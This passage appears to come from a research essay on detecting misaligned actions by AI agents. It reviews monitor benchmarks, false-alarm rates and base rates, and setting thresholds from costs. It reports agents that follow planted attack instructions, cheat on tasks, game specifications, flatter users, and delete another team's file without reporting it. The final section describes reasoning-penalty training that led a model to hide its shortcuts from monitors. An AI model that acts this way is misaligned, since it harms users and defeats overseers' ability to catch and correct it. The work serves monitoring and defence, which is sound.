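To compare detectors, the researchers built a benchmark called MisActBench from 2,264 steps in 558 runs. Three annotators labelled each step independently, with close agreement. They judged 1,264 steps aligned. The other 1,000 included 562 that followed malicious instructions, 210 that did unintended harm and 228 that were irrelevant to the task. The runs with malicious instructions all came from attacks that had succeeded. Unintended harm is rare in normal use, so the researchers also created examples of it. A language model chose a plausible accident, such as deleting a file. An agent then carried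 it out as a separate task, and the researchers spliced the resulting steps into a harmless run.

This benchmark differs from ordinary use in two ways that matter for monitoring. About 44% of its steps are misaligned, far more than one would expect from a working agent. Before labelling began, an annotator also removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. Those steps are typical benign variation, so the results can't show how often a detector would flag them.

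The researchers' detector, DeAction, examines each action before the agent carries it out. A language model first quickly approves actions that are clearly necessary. For the rest, DeAction looks for planted instructions, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's goal. The best version caught 76.8% of the misaligned steps, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 86 of the 1,264 aligned steps, a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. Two earlier methods using the same language model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, caught slightly fewer misaligned steps and flagged 37% and 44% of the aligned ones.

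In live tests, DeAction explained each flag to the agent and let it propose another action, up to three times. For an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate of planted attacks fell from 60% to 6%, and it fell by similar proportions for two other agents. On ordinary tasks without attacks, the three agents' success rates changed by −2.2, +0.6 and +4.7 percentage points. DeAction flagged 16% of all steps in these tests. A false alarm usually caused only a short delay, but that rate would be intolerable if each flag stopped the work.

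### Detectors with other ideas of what is abnormal

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat as anomalous some behaviour that Ning and colleagues would accept. Their detector looks for runs in which the agent fails the task, completes it with redundant steps, or carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. A run is inefficient if a shorter one would have achieved the same outcome. Taken literally, this makes every detour an anomaly. The inefficiency label therefore measures deviation from the optimum and is not directly tied to what the specification forbids.

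The training data consist of 31,742 good runs and a flawed copy of each. The researchers made each copy by altering the good run at a chosen step and having a language model continue from there. When a small model was trained on these pairs, 82.9% of its flags were correct (precision) and it caught 82.5% of the anomalies (recall). It also located and described the faulty step in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for untrained models. In one example, it flagged a repeated cleaning action that an untrained model had overlooked because the task still succeeded. Such a flag is useful to someone who wants to save computing time, but repeated cleaning is rarely a breach of the specification.

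Another detector, *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), uses past behaviour as its baseline. It records the order in which an agent calls its tools during normal runs, then flags a new run as abnormal if its order doesn't fit the earlier patterns or its steps don't make sense together. For example, a clinic's agent might skip the symptom search, or send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The detector did well in simulated healthcare and procurement settings, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. However, it would also flag a sensible new order of tool calls, much as a baseline learned from human games would have flagged AlphaGo's Move 37.

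Test data without normal runs can make any of these detectors look better than it is. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) reports that a fast detector caught 86% and 92% of the anomalies in two outside collections. Neither collection contains normal runs, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On a balanced set, where a language model had created the anomalies by inserting one to three invalid steps into good plans, the detector had 94% precision and 91% recall.

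### Monitors that predict a wrong answer

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequential test to predict whether an agent will fail. A second model, called a verifier, scores the run after every step. The method tests the hypothesis that the final answer will be correct. It uses past runs with known results to estimate how much more likely each sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. This likelihood ratio, updated after each step, is the evidence that the run will fail.

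The ratio is only an estimate, so it may not be a true e-process and Ville's bound may not hold. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold from trusted data. They take the highest value that the ratio reached in each successful calibration run and choose a threshold that few successful runs would exceed. The promise has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, the false-alarm rate is at most α. This requires at least

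n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

successful runs. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 1%, they would set α to 0.009 and δ to 0.001, which requires 765 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

Their experiments allow much higher rates. On a set of general-knowledge questions, with a limit of 40%, the method flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Applying the same limit to the verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of the failures but also 60% of the successes. Stopping nearly a third of good runs may be acceptable when the aim is to save computing time, but an alarm that flags so many of them would be a poor basis for accusing an agent of breaking rules.

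In July 2026, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared this method with a simpler rule, which raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. The simple rule was competitive. On maths problems, E-valuator tended to catch more wrong answers, while the fixed threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. The verifier's quality made a large difference. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors with a purpose-built verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong answers from one model, while monitors that relied on that model's own confidence in its words caught only about half.

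In the maths experiments, an "unsafe" run is one with a wrong answer. Other experiments in the same study use labels for harmful content, which are closer to a specification. E-valuator's labels always record whether the final answer is correct, so an agent that copies the answer key counts as a success and an honest agent that makes an arithmetic slip counts as a failure. The same statistics could detect breaches if someone labelled enough runs for them, and Sadhuka and colleagues suggest extending the method to harmful runs.

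The table shows how each set of labels would treat three cases.

| Labels | What a positive label means | Successful detour | Honest attempt that fails harmlessly | Forbidden shortcut to a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MisActBench | The action fails one of the three conditions | No | No | Yes |
| TrajAD | The run fails, wastes steps or continues when it should stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| TraceAegis | The tool calls depart from earlier runs in order or meaning | Only if unfamiliar | Only if unfamiliar | Only if unfamiliar |
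| E-valuator, and the July study's maths data | The final answer is wrong | No | Yes | No |
| The July study's harm data | The output is harmful | No | No | Only if the output is harmful |

A high score on one of these tasks is only weak evidence of a high score on another. The last column matters most for off-specification behaviour, and only the labels in the first row reliably cover it.

### How often language-model monitors err

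Many developers ask a language model whether another model has misbehaved. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models as monitors of this kind. They collected 1,505 pairs of one bad and one good response to the same task. The miss rate is the share of bad responses that the monitor passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good responses that it flags.

The researchers tried to exclude ordinary mistakes from the bad responses. For example, they labelled an answer sycophantic only if the same model had answered correctly without a misleading hint and then switched to the hint's wrong answer. For specification gaming, two reviewers had to agree that the response exploited a loophole the researchers had planted in the task. These labels are much better evidence of a breach than a wrong final answer is, although the planted hints and loopholes make the cases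 somewhat artificial.

The next table gives overall results for four of the monitors. In the direct version, the monitor answers only yes or no. In the evidence version, it must also quote the passage that shows the misbehaviour.

| Monitor | Misses, direct | False alarms, direct | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
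| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four models but increased false alarms for three. The strength of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio fell from 0.85/0.36 = 2.4 to 0.93/0.58 = 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it also fell for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so attaching a quotation does not seem to make an alarm more trustworthy. Across all 22 models, those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation −0.54).

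These models are old and inexpensive, because Yang and colleagues mostly chose ones that cost less than 10 dollars per million words or word fragments of output. Stronger models may do much better. Training a small model for this task helped only where the training examples resembled the test. After training on insecure code, a model with 4 billion parameters missed none of the insecure code in the test and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of the specification gaming in code. After training on every category, it still missed 70% of specification gaming, more than the 49% it missed before any training.

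### Why most alarms can be false

Now take a much better monitor, which detects 90% of breaches and flags only 1% of acceptable runs. As in chess screening, the share of its alarms that are true depends on how common breaches are. If b is the share of runs that contain a breach, then

share of true alarms = 0.9b / [0.9b + 0.01(1 − b)].

Tests of current agents offer a starting point for choosing realistic values of b. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each model cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

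OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The table shows the same monitor applied to 100,000 runs at each of these rates, and at 1 in 10,000.

| Share of runs with a breach | Breaches | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.8% | 800 | 720 | 992 | 42% |
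| 4.1% | 4,100 | 3,690 | 959 | 79% |
| 8.0% | 8,000 | 7,200 | 920 | 89% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row. The rows differ almost entirely in how many breaches there are to detect, so the same monitor looks less reliable when the agent behaves better.

The same effect applies to DeAction's results. On a benchmark where 44% of steps were misaligned, 90% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of steps were misaligned and its error rates stayed the same, about 10% of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per run. A rate of 6.8% per step gives a 76% chance of at least one false flag in a run of 20 aligned steps, if the errors are independent.

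The rates in the table shouldn't be read as deployment rates, because a test of cheating has to offer the agent something to gain by cheating, and many everyday tasks don't. An average rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could also mean 20% in one scenario and none in the others. Results vary widely between tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks. The measured rates also depend on the detector. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures include only the cheating its transcript-review tool found, and that the tool may have missed cases.

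An operator can estimate the deployment rate from the monitor's own alarms. If a is the share of runs that raise an alarm, then a = 0.9b + 0.01(1 − b), and so

b = (a − 0.01) / 0.89.

An alarm rate of 1.7% therefore suggests that about 0.8% of runs contain a breach. The method is unreliable when breaches are rare. If 1 in 10,000 runs contains a breach, the expected alarm rate is 1.009%, almost the same as with no breaches. If the false-alarm rate were really 1.1% and the agent never broke a rule, the formula would give an estimate of about 11 breaches per 10,000 runs.

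A second check on each flagged run makes alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If 1 in 10,000 runs is a breach and both checks are equally accurate, an independent second check raises the share of alarms that are true from 0.9% to about 45%, but lowers the share of breaches detected from 90% to 81%. Two language models that read the same transcript probably won't be independent, because the same odd but innocent action may mislead both. A check of different evidence, such as the files the agent changed, is more likely to be independent.

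### Setting the threshold from the costs

An alarm that is probably false may still deserve a response. Let p be the probability of a breach given all the evidence, F the cost of responding when there is no breach, and M the extra loss from ignoring a real one. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of pM. The response is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

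p > F / (F + M).

If a missed breach is 500 times as bad as a quick human check, the threshold is 1/501, or 0.2%. A person should then look at every alarm, even at a breach rate of 1 in 10,000, where only 0.9% of alarms are true. If the response is instead to stop a hospital's delivery robots, and a missed breach is only ten times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. An alarm with a 42% chance of being true then justifies stopping the robots, but one with a 0.9% chance doesn't. It often makes sense to start with a quick check and shut the system down only if the check finds something.

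The rule can also set the threshold for a likelihood ratio L, which multiplies the prior odds of a breach:

L > [(1 − b)/b] × [F/M].

If M is 100 times F and b is 1 in 10,000, the ratio must exceed about 100. A sequential test with a 1% limit on false alarms has the same threshold, but only by coincidence, because its threshold doesn't depend on b, M or F. If b were 0.8%, with the same M and F, a ratio of 1.24 would be enough. These calculations assume the monitor has to decide now. If waiting is safe, gathering more evidence may be better than responding to a weak alarm.

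We can also use the harm from a miss (M) and from a false alarm (F) to choose between two settings of a monitor. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for evidence reduced misses by 8 percentage points and increased false alarms by 22. The change is worthwhile only if 0.08bM exceeds 0.22(1 − b)F. A miss therefore has to do more than 2.75 times as much harm as a false alarm when half of the responses are bad (b = 50%), as in the benchmark, and more than 341 times as much when b = 0.8%.

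People will rarely know these losses precisely. M also varies widely between breaches, so a deleted draft should have a different threshold from a deleted customer database. But only the ratio of the two losses matters, and a rough estimate is often enough to decide whether to ignore an alarm, check it or stop the agent.

### When training changes the signal

All of this assumes that the monitor's miss rate in use matches its miss rate in tests, but training the agent can change that rate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which monitors often read for signs of misbehaviour. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

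If a monitor caught every shortcut that the reasoning mentioned and no others, its miss rate would have more than tripled. Its operators would have seen far fewer alarms and might have concluded that the penalty was working. The evidence comes from one accidental run, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. But it does show that penalising the monitored text can make that text less informative. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

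The error rates an operator measured before such training no longer apply afterwards. To measure them again, the operator needs evidence unaffected by the penalty, such as a record of the commands the agent ran. An agent aware of the monitor may also choose when and how to deviate, so its breaches may not look like noise around an optimum.
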